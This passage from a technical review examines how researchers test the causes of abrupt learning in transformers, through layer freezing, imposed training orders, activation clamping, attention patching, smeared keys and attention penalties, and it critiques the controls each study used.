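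delay = (epoch at which the frozen run completes a stage) − (epoch at which the unfrozen run does).

A stage counted as complete once its accuracy reached 95% and stayed there for three more epochs. Delays of up to 10 epochs did not count, and a run that never completed the stage was entered as 1,000.

In the missing-potion task, freezing a transformer layer soon after the model had learned to answer with stones from the prompt caused large delays, and later freezes caused smaller ones. Leaving out a pair of potions splits the cube into two unconnected halves, so the task has two further stages, in which the model learns to choose the correct half and the right stone within it. Freezing any of several layers early often made the model learn to choose the correct half much later, or not at all within 1,000 epochs. The delays in learning to choose the right stone within that half were shorter.

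Freezing the embeddings had no noticeable effect on choosing the stone and little effect on choosing the half. In composition and decomposition, transformer layers also often had longer windows than the embeddings. One exception was the final stage of decomposition with three-potion sequences.

This is good evidence that finishing one stage doesn't mean a layer has finished learning what the next stage needs. Saha and colleagues also present it as causal evidence for the order of the stages. That claim is harder to accept because no run blocked the first stage while leaving the later ones free to develop, so the experiments can't show that the first stage had to come first.

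Average delays can also be misleading. If freezing delays two seeds by 50 epochs and the third never completes the stage, the mean delay is about 367 epochs, which describes none of the three runs. Even without freezing, only about 7% of runs completed the last stage of the missing-potion task across all the settings tried. A freeze could therefore make an already fragile run fail without removing anything specific to the task.

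The short window for embeddings may not hold for language models. Alchemy needs only about twenty different tokens, and the model gives each a vector of 256 numbers. Random vectors of that length are almost at right angles to one another, so later layers can tell the tokens apart even if the embeddings are never trained. A language model also has to represent similarities between tens of thousands of tokens, and random embeddings are a much worse starting point for that.

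### When attention has to follow the output layer

The experiments of Bietti and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that attention can't learn before the output weights. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, prove a result of this kind for a much simpler task. The model must detect whether a string of any length, drawn from an alphabet of d symbols, contains a target symbol s. It isn't given the target in advance.

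The transformer has one attention head and a linear output layer. If γᵢ is the total share of attention that falls on copies of symbol i, and βᵢ is that symbol's output weight, the model computes

f = Σ βᵢ γᵢ − 1.

The output should be 1 if the string contains s and −1 if it doesn't. A nearly perfect solution sets β to 2 for the target and 0 for everything else, and puts almost all attention on the target whenever it occurs.

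Training the output weights alone can't reach this solution. Suppose attention stays evenly spread. A string that repeats a single wrong symbol has to give −1, so every wrong symbol needs an output weight of 0. The target's output weight then has to be 20 if the target appears once among 10 symbols, but 200 if it appears once among 100. Training attention alone also fails. When a string repeats one symbol i, all the attention falls on that symbol whatever the attention weights are, so the output is βᵢ − 1. A fixed set of output weights can therefore be right on such strings for at most one target.

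A plan that trains attention first and the output second also fails, even though both layers get to learn. If αᵢ is the attention score of symbol i, then

∂f/∂αᵢ = γᵢ (βᵢ − Σ βⱼ γⱼ).

Attention moves towards symbols whose output weights are above the current average. If all the output weights are equal, the attention weights don't move. If they differ by chance, attention moves towards symbols with no particular connection to the target. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that after one attention step from evenly spread attention, there is some target for which no output weights can bring the loss below a fixed positive level. This holds for any step size and any initial output weights chosen without knowledge of the target.

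Their successful plan starts with all weights at zero and has three phases. It takes one gradient step on the output weights, then one on the attention weights, and then trains the output weights until the loss is as low as desired. In the first step, strings that contain the target increase the output weights of all their symbols. Because the target is in every one of those strings, its output weight grows the most. With 50 symbols, it ends up about twice as large as any other, so the attention step can pick out the target.

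The plan is more useful for the proof than for practical training. With 50 symbols, a first step size of 10 and a target loss of 0.1, the theorem requires a step size of about 40,000 for attention, followed by about 1,800 output steps. But Han and Ghoshdastidar also tested the order experimentally, with random starting weights and 50 seeds per task. The tasks included the one above (occurrence), versions with two targets where at least one (OR) or both (AND) had to appear, and strings from a two-letter alphabet that count as positive if their first and last letters match (even pairs). They also used a simplified form of Bietti and colleagues' bigram task in which the first layer already attends to the previous token. The test accuracies were as follows.

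| Training plan | Occurrence | OR | AND | Even pairs | In-context bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Output, then attention | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

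On four of these five tasks, only the three-phase plan consistently matched ordinary training. It also did so on a sixth task, in which the model predicts a number that depends on a single position in the input. In the theorem, failure means not bringing the loss close to zero. Training only the output failed in this sense on occurrence (first column), even though its 86% accuracy was well above chance.

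On the AND task, however, training only attention did about as well as the three-phase plan. One head can't solve this task, so the model had four, and the attention phases had many steps instead of one. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads and random output weights, some heads favour a target symbol from the start, so their attention gets a useful signal even before the output is trained. They expect the order to matter most in narrow, shallow models. For the occurrence task, they prove that training only the output still fails with up to about √d heads (if the output weights aren't too large), whereas d heads are enough if each already attends to a different symbol. Nobody knows how many heads attention-first training needs.

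### Imposed orders and ordinary training

When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained both layers together on the occurrence task, the output weight for the target separated from the others first. Attention started to move noticeably around step 31 and was close to its final state by step 127. Attention also lagged behind the output layer on the AND, in-context bigram and single-position tasks. On the even pairs task, the output layer led only briefly, and attention reached its final state first.

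In ordinary training on occurrence, the target's output weight also rose above its final value and then fell back while attention was still sharpening. The three-phase plan can't reproduce this overshoot because it keeps the output fixed during the attention step. Han and Ghoshdastidar conclude that the overshoot isn't necessary for learning, and acknowledge that their analysis can't explain it.

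Two proofs about induction heads show even more clearly how little a successful training order can reveal, because they train the attention layers in opposite orders. Bietti and colleagues train the second layer's attention before the first layer's. *Unveiling Induction Heads* trains the feed-forward layer, then the first attention layer, then the second, and arrives at a generalised induction head. It generalises a 2024 analysis by Nichani and colleagues from sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token to sequences in which each token depends on several.

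Both orders can work because the models differ at the start of training. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, the second attention layer has one trainable number, which sets how sharply the layer attends. The layer compares like with like from the beginning, so it doesn't have to learn what to match. The model also directly outputs the tokens it retrieves, so there is no output matrix to learn.

The proof also assumes that each first-layer head starts out favouring a different earlier position. The paper describes this as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads, but the formal condition is much stronger. With three heads and a window of three positions, it implies that each head starts with at least 98.9% of its attention on its assigned position. This leaves the first layer very little to learn in its own phase, so the proof provides little evidence about when a first layer would learn if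 its attention started evenly spread.

*Unveiling Induction Heads* says it trains the model in stages mainly to simplify the analysis, and it reports similar convergence when the whole model trains at once. This suggests that staged training doesn't change the final mechanism, but it doesn't show the order in which the mechanism's parts form when they train together.

### Confounds and controls

Freezing part of a network can delay an ability even if that part isn't necessary for it. Freezing one of four layers, for example, leaves about a quarter fewer weights to train, so some slowdown is likely whatever the layer does. One control is to freeze a similar number of weights elsewhere in the network. If only one of the two freezes delays the ability, the number of frozen weights alone is unlikely to explain the delay. To support a claim that the part is necessary, the experiment should also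 show that the ability doesn't appear even in a much longer run with the part frozen, and that it appears soon after the part is unfrozen.

The unfrozen comparison run should start from the same checkpoint as the frozen run and train on the same batches in the same order. Repeating the unfrozen run with the batches reshuffled also helps to measure how much the formation time varies without a freeze. This matters when researchers select runs that converged early, as Saha and colleagues did for their main analysis, because even an unfrozen repeat with new batches would probably look delayed compared with an unusually fast run.

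The absence of a delay is also ambiguous, because other parts of the network can compensate for the frozen one. In a four-layer transformer, either of the first two layers could copy the previous token. If an experimenter freezes the first layer, the second may learn the copying and a later layer may use it, with little delay, even if the first layer would have done the copying in an ordinary run. Bietti and colleagues found room for this kind of compensation when they gave each layer four heads. One head did most of the previous-token copying, but several heads in the second layer shared the induction behaviour.

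To detect compensation, the experimenter can freeze the two candidate parts separately and then together. A delay in learning that appears only when both are frozen suggests that either part is sufficient on its own. Ablating heads at the end of the frozen run then shows which part compensated.

A frozen random layer still carries information. When Bietti and colleagues froze K₁, the first layer kept mixing each character into the positions after it. The layer's random value and output matrices, which the simplified model never trains, turned those characters into marks. Such a random matrix roughly preserves a vector's length and rotates it by nearly 90 degrees, so the marks are easy to distinguish from the characters themselves. K₂ therefore learned from weak marks while K₁ was frozen, and the experiment doesn't show that K₂ can learn without any marks.

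Deleting the frozen layer's output would directly test whether K₂ needs the weak marks. If it does, it should stop learning when they disappear. Redrawing the random weights tests whether one lucky set of starting values supplied the useful information.

The experimenter should check that the frozen weights stay fixed. Many optimisers carry over part of earlier updates (momentum) or shrink the weights at every step (weight decay), so a weight can change even when its gradient is zero. Comparing the weights at the start and end of the freeze shows whether any have changed.

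To test whether one part is delaying another's learning, an experimenter can also supply the first part early. For example, they could copy a trained O₂ into a new model, freeze it, and check whether the attention matrices start learning at once. In Bietti and colleagues' simplified model, this should work if both runs use the same random embeddings and second-layer value matrix, because O₂ stores links between vectors that these produce. In an ordinary transformer, the copied matrix might not fit the vectors that the new run develops. Prescribing activations such as attention patterns avoids this problem, because a pattern only specifies which positions a head attends to, whatever vectors the model uses.

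## Clamping activations during training

An experimenter clamps an activation by setting it to a prescribed value at every training step while the weights elsewhere in the network train as usual. If a circuit works only when all its parts do, clamping every part but one to its finished form shows how fast the remaining part can develop when the others already work.

### How three weights produce a plateau

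Suppose a model has three weights, a, b and c, and predicts perfectly when their product is 1:

L = ½(1 − abc)².

With very small gradient steps, a changes at the rate

da/dt = (1 − abc)bc,

and the rates for b and c have the same form. Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If all three weights start at 0.01, each begins to grow at a rate of only 0.0001, because the gradient for each weight contains the product of the other two.

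The weights stay equal, so a single number x describes them all. While x is small, dx/dt is about x², which gives x = 1/(100 − t). The plateau therefore lasts about 1/0.01 = 100 units of time. After 90 units, x is only 0.1 and the loss has fallen from 0.500 to 0.499. Over the next ten units, the loss falls to about 0.004.

If c is clamped at its final value of 1, the early growth rate becomes dx/dt ≈ x, so x grows exponentially as 0.01eᵗ and the plateau lasts about ln(100) = 4.6 units. If b is also fixed at 1, then da/dt = 1 − a. The gap between a and 1 then shrinks exponentially, and so does the loss, without a plateau. In this case a gets halfway to 1 in less than one unit of time, whereas in the full model it barely moves for 90 units.

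This illustration simplifies a model that has vectors in place of the three weights. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) prove that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle point, where the loss has no slope but falls in some directions and rises in others. A small step of size ε in a favourable direction lowers the loss in proportion to ε³, compared with ε² when there are only two vectors, so the plateau is harder to leave when more parts interact.

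The plateau's length also depends on the starting weights. If they start at 0.001 instead of 0.01, the plateau grows from 100 units to 1,000 with three learned weights, but only from 4.6 to 6.9 with two. With two weights, the length grows logarithmically as the starting weights shrink, the same relationship that Zhang and colleagues found for attention with merged key and query matrices.

The calculation suggests looking for the interacting parts of a real circuit by clamping one computation after another until the loss curve for the remaining computations has no plateau.

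### Learning labels for handwritten characters

Singh and colleagues applied this method to a task with the same form as A 0 B 1 A, using images from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two images with their labels, followed by a query image of one of the two characters. The standard set-up had 50 characters, with one image of each, and five labels assigned at random in each sequence. That gives 78,400 different training sequences.

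A fixed image-recognition network turned the images into embeddings. The transformer had two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. Only its prediction of the last label counted towards the loss.

The model soon reached 50% accuracy and stayed there for a while. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so it had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the context, but not which one. Then the loss dropped abruptly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The model also did well on characters and pairs of labels it had not seen in training.

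All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour, and Head 3's was the strongest. The trained model's accuracy stayed around 98% without Head 3, and also with Head 3 as the only second-layer head. To test whether learning needed several heads, Singh and colleagues retrained the model eight times from the same initial weights, each time leaving a different head on and switching off the other seven throughout training. The model learned the task with any one of the heads, but the phase change came later than in the full model. The extra heads therefore speed up learning but are not necessary for it.

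Head 3 was the fastest alone, which may explain why it formed first in the full model. But Head 1 formed second in the full model despite being the third slowest alone. When Singh and colleagues trained Head 3 with just one other head, the loss curves came close to the full model's. One head evidently changes how others develop, so a head's speed alone is a poor guide to when it will form in the full model.

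### Clamping the steps of the induction circuit

Singh and colleagues divided the induction circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. The head copies that token's content into the stream at the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the stream.
4. The second-layer head matches its query to the right key.
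5. It copies the label it finds to the output.

They call the third step routing. Reading queries and keys belongs to matching, while reading values belongs to copying.

The first two steps can be clamped by using a first layer that has already learned them, but the result depends on which network the layer came from. Singh and colleagues trained three networks from different seeds, took the first layer of each, and attached it to an untrained second layer that started from one of the three seeds. Although all three first layers contained working previous-token heads, the second layer learned much faster with the first layer from its own seed than with either of the others. This is because each first layer writes its output along its own directions.

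Singh and colleagues clamped activations in the model with only Head 3 active in the second layer, because it was the simplest version that still had a phase change.

| Steps clamped | How they clamped them | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Plateau, then a phase change |
| 1 | One first-layer head gives all its attention to the previous token | Similar to no clamp |
| 1 and 2 | The second layer matches against a shifted copy of the sequence | Much shorter phase change |
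| All of matching (1, 2, 4 and half of 3) | Head 3 gives all its attention to the right label | Smooth exponential decay |
| All of copying (5 and half of 3) | Head 3's attention scores for the two labels become the output scores | Short plateau, then a quick phase change |
| 1, 2 and all of copying | Shifted sequence and direct output scores together | Closer to exponential decay |

The shifted sequence needs two passes through the network. For A 0 B 1 A, the second layer first receives A A 0 B A, in which each of the middle three positions holds the token that came before it. Singh and colleagues save the attention pattern from this pass and reuse it in a second pass, where the layer takes its values from the original sequence. The head can then attend to the second position, because the A there in the first pass matches the query, and copy the 0 that is there in the second pass.

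The copying clamp sets the output score of each label in the context to the attention score that the query gave that label, and sets the scores of all other labels to −1 billion. The model then answers correctly whenever the right label gets the higher attention score.

Singh and colleagues report that the phase change lasted about 200,000 iterations without a clamp, 75,000 with the first two steps clamped and 50,000 with copying clamped. An iteration here probably means one training sequence, since their appendix measures the length of training in sequences. Each weight update used a batch of 32 sequences, so the three durations would be about 6,250, 2,340 and 1,560 updates.

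Singh and colleagues infer that three subcircuits interact to produce the phase change. The first attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second matches the query to the right key, and the third copies the label to the output. Researchers had expected the first two but often assumed that copying the label was easy to learn. The clamping experiments support a role for label copying in the phase change, because the model learns matching much faster when it doesn't also have to learn to copy the label.

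Clamping heads to a perfect attention pattern for one subcircuit can also slow learning by damaging another subcircuit that uses the same heads. When Singh and colleagues forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, the model learned much more slowly, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. In the finished network, ablating the five heads that didn't attend to the previous token reduced accuracy to 34%, even though the second layer kept its normal attention patterns.

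### Which subcircuit does a harder task delay?

Adding characters or labels to the task delayed the phase change. To find out why, Singh and colleagues clamped two subcircuits at a time and watched the third learn.

Matching took longer to learn when the data had more characters, which makes sense because a larger set of characters requires finer distinctions between queries and keys. Copying did not take longer. Adding labels made copying take much longer to learn, since it had to be more precise, but did not slow matching. Clamping only the first-layer subcircuit could not separate these two causes, because both changes to the data then slowed the rest of the circuit.

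Half of this result follows from how the clamps work. With the shifted sequence and direct output scores, the second layer compares the query character only with the two characters in the context, so more labels can't slow matching. Similarly, when Head 3 always attends to the right label, the characters can affect copying only indirectly. The informative findings are that more characters slow matching and more labels slow copying. In an ordinary network, characters and labels share the same residual stream, so more labels could still interfere with matching.

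The delays mostly appeared across five seeds, although some unclamped runs with 15 labels took no longer than runs with 10. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary may delay induction heads in language models for the same reason. Their experiment doesn't test this, and a larger vocabulary would change the text's statistics as well as the number of possible outputs.

### The same subcircuit under a progress measure

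A progress measure evaluates a subcircuit from a normal training run as if the rest of the circuit were already perfect. Singh and colleagues replaced a head's attention pattern with the ideal one at each saved checkpoint of an ordinary run, then measured the loss. For the copying subcircuit, they gave Head 3 perfect attention. The clamped run used the same perfect attention, but from the first step of training.

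The progress measure correctly showed that copying developed faster than the combination of everything after the first step. But both of its curves contained a phase change, while clamping during training showed that copying alone developed smoothly. Like restricted loss, the progress measure evaluates checkpoints by measuring how well one part of the model would do if the rest didn't interfere.

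The three-weight model shows how clamping only during evaluation differs from clamping throughout training. Suppose b and c learn normally, and the experimenter sets them to 1 only to evaluate a at each checkpoint. The measured loss is ½(1 − a)². It starts at 0.490 and is still 0.480 after 50 units and 0.405 after 90, because a has hardly grown, and then it drops quickly. If b and c had been held at 1 throughout training, a would have received a strong gradient from the start and this loss would have decayed exponentially.

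Singh and colleagues conclude that progress measures are correlational and clamping is causal. Explaining a plateau still requires both, because clamping shows how quickly a part could have developed with the others already in place, and a progress measure is needed to show when it actually developed in the original run.

A training step on a clamped network takes about three times as much computation as evaluating a checkpoint, because it requires a backward pass as well as a forward one. But clamped networks may need far fewer steps, so Singh and colleagues expect that clamping will sometimes take less computation overall. Progress measures don't require the training data, so researchers can use them on models whose developers publish only checkpoints.

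### How clamps can mislead

Every clamp changes the problem that the rest of the network has to solve. In an ordinary network, the first layer adds information about A to the residual stream at the label 0, so the second layer has to separate that information from the label. The shifted sequence keeps the two apart, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge makes the task easier. Some of the shortening of the phase change may therefore come from the simpler input rather than from the previous-token head.

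Smooth learning doesn't prove that a subcircuit has no interacting parts, either. Copying a label uses the label's embedding, the value and output matrices and the final output layer, all of which are trained. In the two-weight version of the product model, starting both weights at 0.01 produces a plateau of 4.6 units. If both start at 0.5, their product is halfway to its target after 0.55 units and the loss falls from the beginning. An exponential curve may therefore mean that only one part is left to learn, or that several parts are being learned but didn't start close to zero.

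Clamping can also make a network learn something it would not normally learn. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues clamped how one head split its attention between the two labels, trying different splits, while the other heads learned normally. When the head gave all its attention to the right label, the loss decayed exponentially. Learning slowed as the split became more equal, and the usual phase change returned when it was exactly equal. This control shows that clamping a head speeds up learning only if the clamped pattern contains useful information.

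However, the loss again decayed exponentially when the head attended only to the *wrong* label. The model copied both labels from the context and then subtracted the wrong one. Although the network can learn this mechanism quickly once a clamp supplies a key part, the mechanism doesn't form in ordinary training with more than two labels, perhaps because an imperfect version doesn't work well across different pairs of labels.

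Fast learning under a clamp is evidence that the clamped part can limit the speed of training, but it doesn't show that an ordinary run would have built the remaining parts in the same way. To test this, an experimenter could clamp the part briefly, release it, and compare the finished mechanism with that of an ordinary run. If the new mechanism persists only while the clamp is on, its learning curve is weak evidence about normal training.

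### Supplying attention patterns to larger models

A researcher who doesn't know the ideal attention pattern can take one from a trained model. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, call this attention patching. They trained an eight-layer language model with 44 million weights, not counting embeddings, on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the model with new wordings of the same facts so that it couldn't pass by reciting sentences.

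The model quickly learned how common each attribute value was, then stopped improving for a while before it began to learn facts about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that during the plateau the model was still learning to attend to the right words. When it failed to predict a birthplace, the gradient from that error had to flow back to the person's name, which works poorly if the model attends to other words.

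To test this, they saved checkpoints from a reference run and trained new models from scratch, replacing each new model's attention patterns throughout training with those produced by one checkpoint. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated it. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those from before training. At that stage the reference model attended mainly to words that indicate the type of attribute, which helps it learn the overall frequencies but not the facts about each person.

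This is strong evidence that attention limits learning in a model much closer to practical models than the two-layer transformer is. The experiment doesn't isolate a particular circuit, because the patch replaces the attention patterns throughout the network. Zucchet and colleagues therefore also measured attention to the name when the model predicted the first token of an attribute. This attention rose throughout the plateau, as their explanation predicts. A reference model trained on the same people might also pass on some information about them through its attention patterns. Training the reference model on different people would help to rule this out.

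Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, adjusted attention by degrees instead of replacing it. Their main task gives the model 16 numbers, and it has to write out the first number followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Most experiments used a transformer with a single layer, one head and no softmax. In the correct solution, each output position attends only to the one or two numbers it needs. Gopalani and Hu measured progress as

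APM = (total absolute attention on the right positions) / (total absolute attention).

This measure rose gradually to nearly 0.8 and was already increasing while the loss barely moved. During the plateau, the model tended to repeat the same output, and its internal states at different positions became nearly parallel.

They then multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant, starting at various points in training. With a factor of 10, the model learned sooner, repeated itself less and kept its internal states more distinct. Factors of 0.2 and 0.5 prolonged the plateau. Since attention in this model doesn't have to add up to one, a factor of 10 both redirects attention and makes the useful signal larger. The larger signal could also strengthen the gradients in later layers. The experiment is therefore less specific than a clamp that only moves attention between positions.

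In a third experiment, Gopalani and Hu fixed the embeddings and the weights that determine attention at their final values and retrained the later layers, and there was no longer a significant plateau. Fixing the feed-forward layer at its final values didn't remove the plateau, and neither did fixing the embeddings together with the output layer. They conclude that attention is the main bottleneck.

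The comparison may be uneven, though, because the attention weights kept the embeddings they were trained with, while the trained feed-forward layer was paired with new ones. Singh and colleagues' experiment with first layers from other seeds shows how harmful such a mismatch can be. The plateau may therefore have remained because a good feed-forward layer doesn't help, or because the rest of the network can't easily learn to use this particular one.

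### Smeared keys

An experimenter can also make a mechanism easier to form without fixing it in place. Olsson and colleagues changed the keys in their models so that each one could include information about the token before it. For each attention head, the new key at position j is

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

where s is a trainable number between 0 and 1. They call this a smeared-key architecture. In A 0 B 1 A, the key at the 0 now includes some of the key for A, so the final A can match it without a previous-token head. When s is close to 1, the head behaves much as usual, and when s is close to 0, it searches almost entirely by what came before each token.

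"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" predicted that if induction heads were the main source of in-context learning, even a one-layer transformer should go through the phase change when given smeared keys. If induction heads were only one of several important sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at its usual time. With smeared keys, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, though they otherwise develop little of it, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual.

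The smeared-key experiment is better evidence than the timing of ordinary runs, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect moved with it. Smeared keys also constrain the network less than a fixed attention pattern does, because the model learns how much of the previous token to use. But they may help any mechanism that depends on neighbouring tokens, including ones unrelated to induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, and they caution that larger models may also use other mechanisms.

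### Suppressing syntactic attention

Some properties involve too many heads to clamp one at a time. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied attention between grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. They trained BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In ordinary training, some heads abruptly specialised in grammatical relations, and BERT's accuracy on a grammar test improved sharply soon afterwards.

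Pruning heads from the finished model can't show whether learning depended on this attention, and it may do damage even if the attention has lost its purpose, because other computations have become entangled with it. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(i, j), summed over grammatically related words i and j,

where L₀ is the ordinary loss and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. Unlike a clamp, the extra term doesn't fix the attention at a chosen value, and the model can accept some of the penalty if the attention is useful enough.

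After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were as follows.

| Attention between related words | Loss on hidden words | Accuracy on grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Applying the penalty throughout training prevented the usual jump in grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar. This is too strong if it means all grammatical ability, because the suppressed model scored 0.67 on this test, where random guessing would give 0.50. They acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the necessary information.

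The penalty also discourages attention to words that are often nearby and are informative for reasons other than grammar. Penalising attention between equally close but grammatically unrelated words would help to separate these effects. If this control did similar damage, the original result would reflect the loss of attention to nearby words in general.

With the penalty on, an early drop in the loss at about 6,000 steps came sooner than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues infer that suppressing syntactic attention helped another strategy develop. When they removed the penalty before this drop, syntactic attention could still form, sometimes earlier or more strongly than usual. When they removed it well after the drop, syntactic attention never rose sharply as it usually does. Removing the penalty during the drop produced the worst models.

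The timing experiment suggests that the two strategies compete and that syntactic attention can emerge only during a limited period. The evidence that brief suppression helps is weaker. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps of suppression because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, then reported the improvement at that same point, so some of this small improvement could come from the selection. The improvement was no longer significant after longer training.

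### When in-context learning appears and fades

Two strategies can also share some parts of a network and compete for others. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a new version of the Omniglot task. It had 12,800 characters, many of them flipped or rotated versions of others, with 20 images of each. This time each character kept the same label throughout training, and that label always appeared in the context next to another image of the same character. The model could therefore read the answer from the context or learn the labels in its weights.

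A two-layer transformer first developed in-context learning but later lost it. It then relied on remembering which label belonged to the query character, but could answer only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. To compare the two strategies, they swapped the labels. If characters X and Y had labels 24 and 25 in training, the model might see X 25 Y 24 X. In-context learning gives the answer 25, while the later strategy gives 24.

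Both strategies used nearly the same second layer, which found a label and copied it to the output. The first layer changed. While the model relied on the context, some first-layer heads made each label attend to the character before it. Later, the labels mainly attended to themselves. Singh and colleagues combined the first layer from each checkpoint with the second layer from the end of training. For checkpoints after the initial phase change, this hardly changed the model's behaviour.

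The strategies therefore competed in the first layer but could help each other in the second. To test this, Singh and colleagues changed the training data so that labels varied between sequences and only in-context learning could work. A new model trained on this data made little progress for a long time. When they fixed its second layer and output weights at their final values from the original run, it learned quickly.

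Those weights might have been useful because the original model had once relied on in-context learning. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another model on data that permitted only the later strategy and took its second layer and output weights at various checkpoints. Weights from between about 10 and 32 million training sequences helped a new model learn from the context. Earlier and later weights didn't, which suggests that the second layer has to develop first but later becomes too specialised. This is stronger evidence for cooperation, because in-context learning would not have helped the model that supplied the weights.

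Singh and colleagues ran two further experiments that ruled out simpler explanations for why in-context learning appears at all. In one, they prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, which blocked in-context learning. The later strategy still developed much as usual, so it didn't need in-context learning to come first. In the other, they retrained the model with the three heads that had supported in-context learning switched off from the start. In-context learning still appeared, slightly later and using other heads, so it didn't depend on those three starting with favorable weights.

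Singh and colleagues summarise these dynamics in a model with four learned vectors. In simplified notation, its loss is

L = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + κ‖a ⊗ d‖².

E₁ is the squared error when a, b and c represent in-context learning, and E₂ is the squared error when d, b and c represent the later strategy. The symbol ⊗ means all products of the vectors' entries. The two strategies share b and c, and the last term penalises having both a and d. The vector d has 160 entries and the others have 20 each, which makes d slower to learn. In simulations, a grows first and then shrinks towards zero as d grows.

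The value of μ determines which strategy remains at the end of training. When μ is positive, some loss remains even when E₁ is zero, unless E₂ is also zero, so training favours the later strategy. When μ is zero, either strategy can bring the product of errors to zero, so the one learned faster remains. The model therefore predicts that in-context learning will persist if it becomes as accurate as the competing strategy.

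In the original task, in-context learning required matching two different drawings of the same character, while the later strategy only required connecting a drawing to a fixed label. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the matching image in the context identical to the query. In-context learning then appeared and remained dominant. The same change prevented it from declining in a 12-layer transformer with feed-forward layers, although in the comparison run without the change, it hadn't completely faded by the end of training.

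The change in the data was based on the model, so this tests the model better than checking whether it reproduces the original curves. But the result mainly supports the role of μ. A model with separate copies of b and c for each strategy could make the same prediction, since nothing would make the faster strategy give way once it had no disadvantage. The evidence that the strategies help each other comes from the experiments with fixed second-layer weights.

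## Varying the data to test predicted timing and thresholds

Some theories predict how much sooner or later a mechanism will form when the training data change, or how much data it needs to form at all. Researchers test such predictions by training many copies of a model on data that differ in one property and comparing the outcomes.

A wrong theory is less likely to pass this test than to match a single training curve. A theorist can often fit one run by choosing a constant that puts the predicted drop in the loss in the right place, but here the same constant has to work for every run. For example, Muşat and colleagues predict that the time an induction circuit takes to form grows with the square of N, the number of item-label pairs in the context. Whatever the constant, quadrupling N should then make the circuit take 16 times as long to form, compared with 4 times under a linear law.

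The range of contexts matters too. Two runs with formation times T₁ and T₂ give an estimated exponent of

p = ln(T₂/T₁) / ln(N₂/N₁).

If random variation doubles one of the times, the estimate of p shifts by 0.5 when the context lengths differ by a factor of 4, but by only 0.17 when they differ by a factor of 64. A shift of 0.5 is half the gap between the two laws.

### Early sweeps of data properties

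The first sweeps tested which properties of the data matter, without making numerical predictions. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models to label an image after seeing a few labelled examples. In-context learning grew stronger and in-weights learning weaker when images of the same class appeared in clusters (burstiness), when images within a class varied more, and when class membership wasn't fixed. Only a Zipfian distribution, in which a few classes are very common and most are rare, produced strong learning of both kinds.

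Reddy (2023), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning in an In-Context Classification Task*, made burstiness continuously variable rather than on or off. He also described an induction head with three parameters that correspond to the α, β and γ in Muşat and colleagues' analysis. Reddy wrote these parameters into his model directly, whereas Muşat and colleagues derived them from gradient descent.

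### Where the quadratic law comes from

The law applies to the simplified transformer when only those three of its 19 coordinates can change. For large N, the growth rates early in training are approximately

dγ/dt = (1 − γ)/N,

dβ/dt = γe^α/(2N²),

dα/dt = β × dβ/dt.

The first equation has a factor of 1/N because attention is spread evenly, so the right label gets only a small share of it. For β, there is a second factor of the same order, because with the first layer untrained, the mark at the right label contains only about 1/(2N) of the matching item. The last equation shows that α can't grow until β has grown.

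If each number counts as formed when it reaches 1/2, these equations give about 0.7N for γ, N² for β and 1.7N² for α.

Muşat and colleagues trained the three-coordinate model with different values of N and found that the formation times followed a quadratic curve, although they didn't fit an exponent. The vectors had length 256, and orthogonal inputs need at least two dimensions per pair, so N was at most 128. The model met all the theorem's assumptions, including orthogonal inputs, so the agreement is good evidence that the algebra is right but doesn't test the assumptions.

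To separate the curves for α and β, Muşat and colleagues lowered the threshold for both from 0.5 to 0.1. β then takes about 0.2N² + N, and the linear term is larger until N reaches 5. Going from 4 to 16 pairs would multiply β's time by only about 10, compared with 16 for a purely quadratic time. A sweep over short contexts could therefore make a correct quadratic law look wrong.

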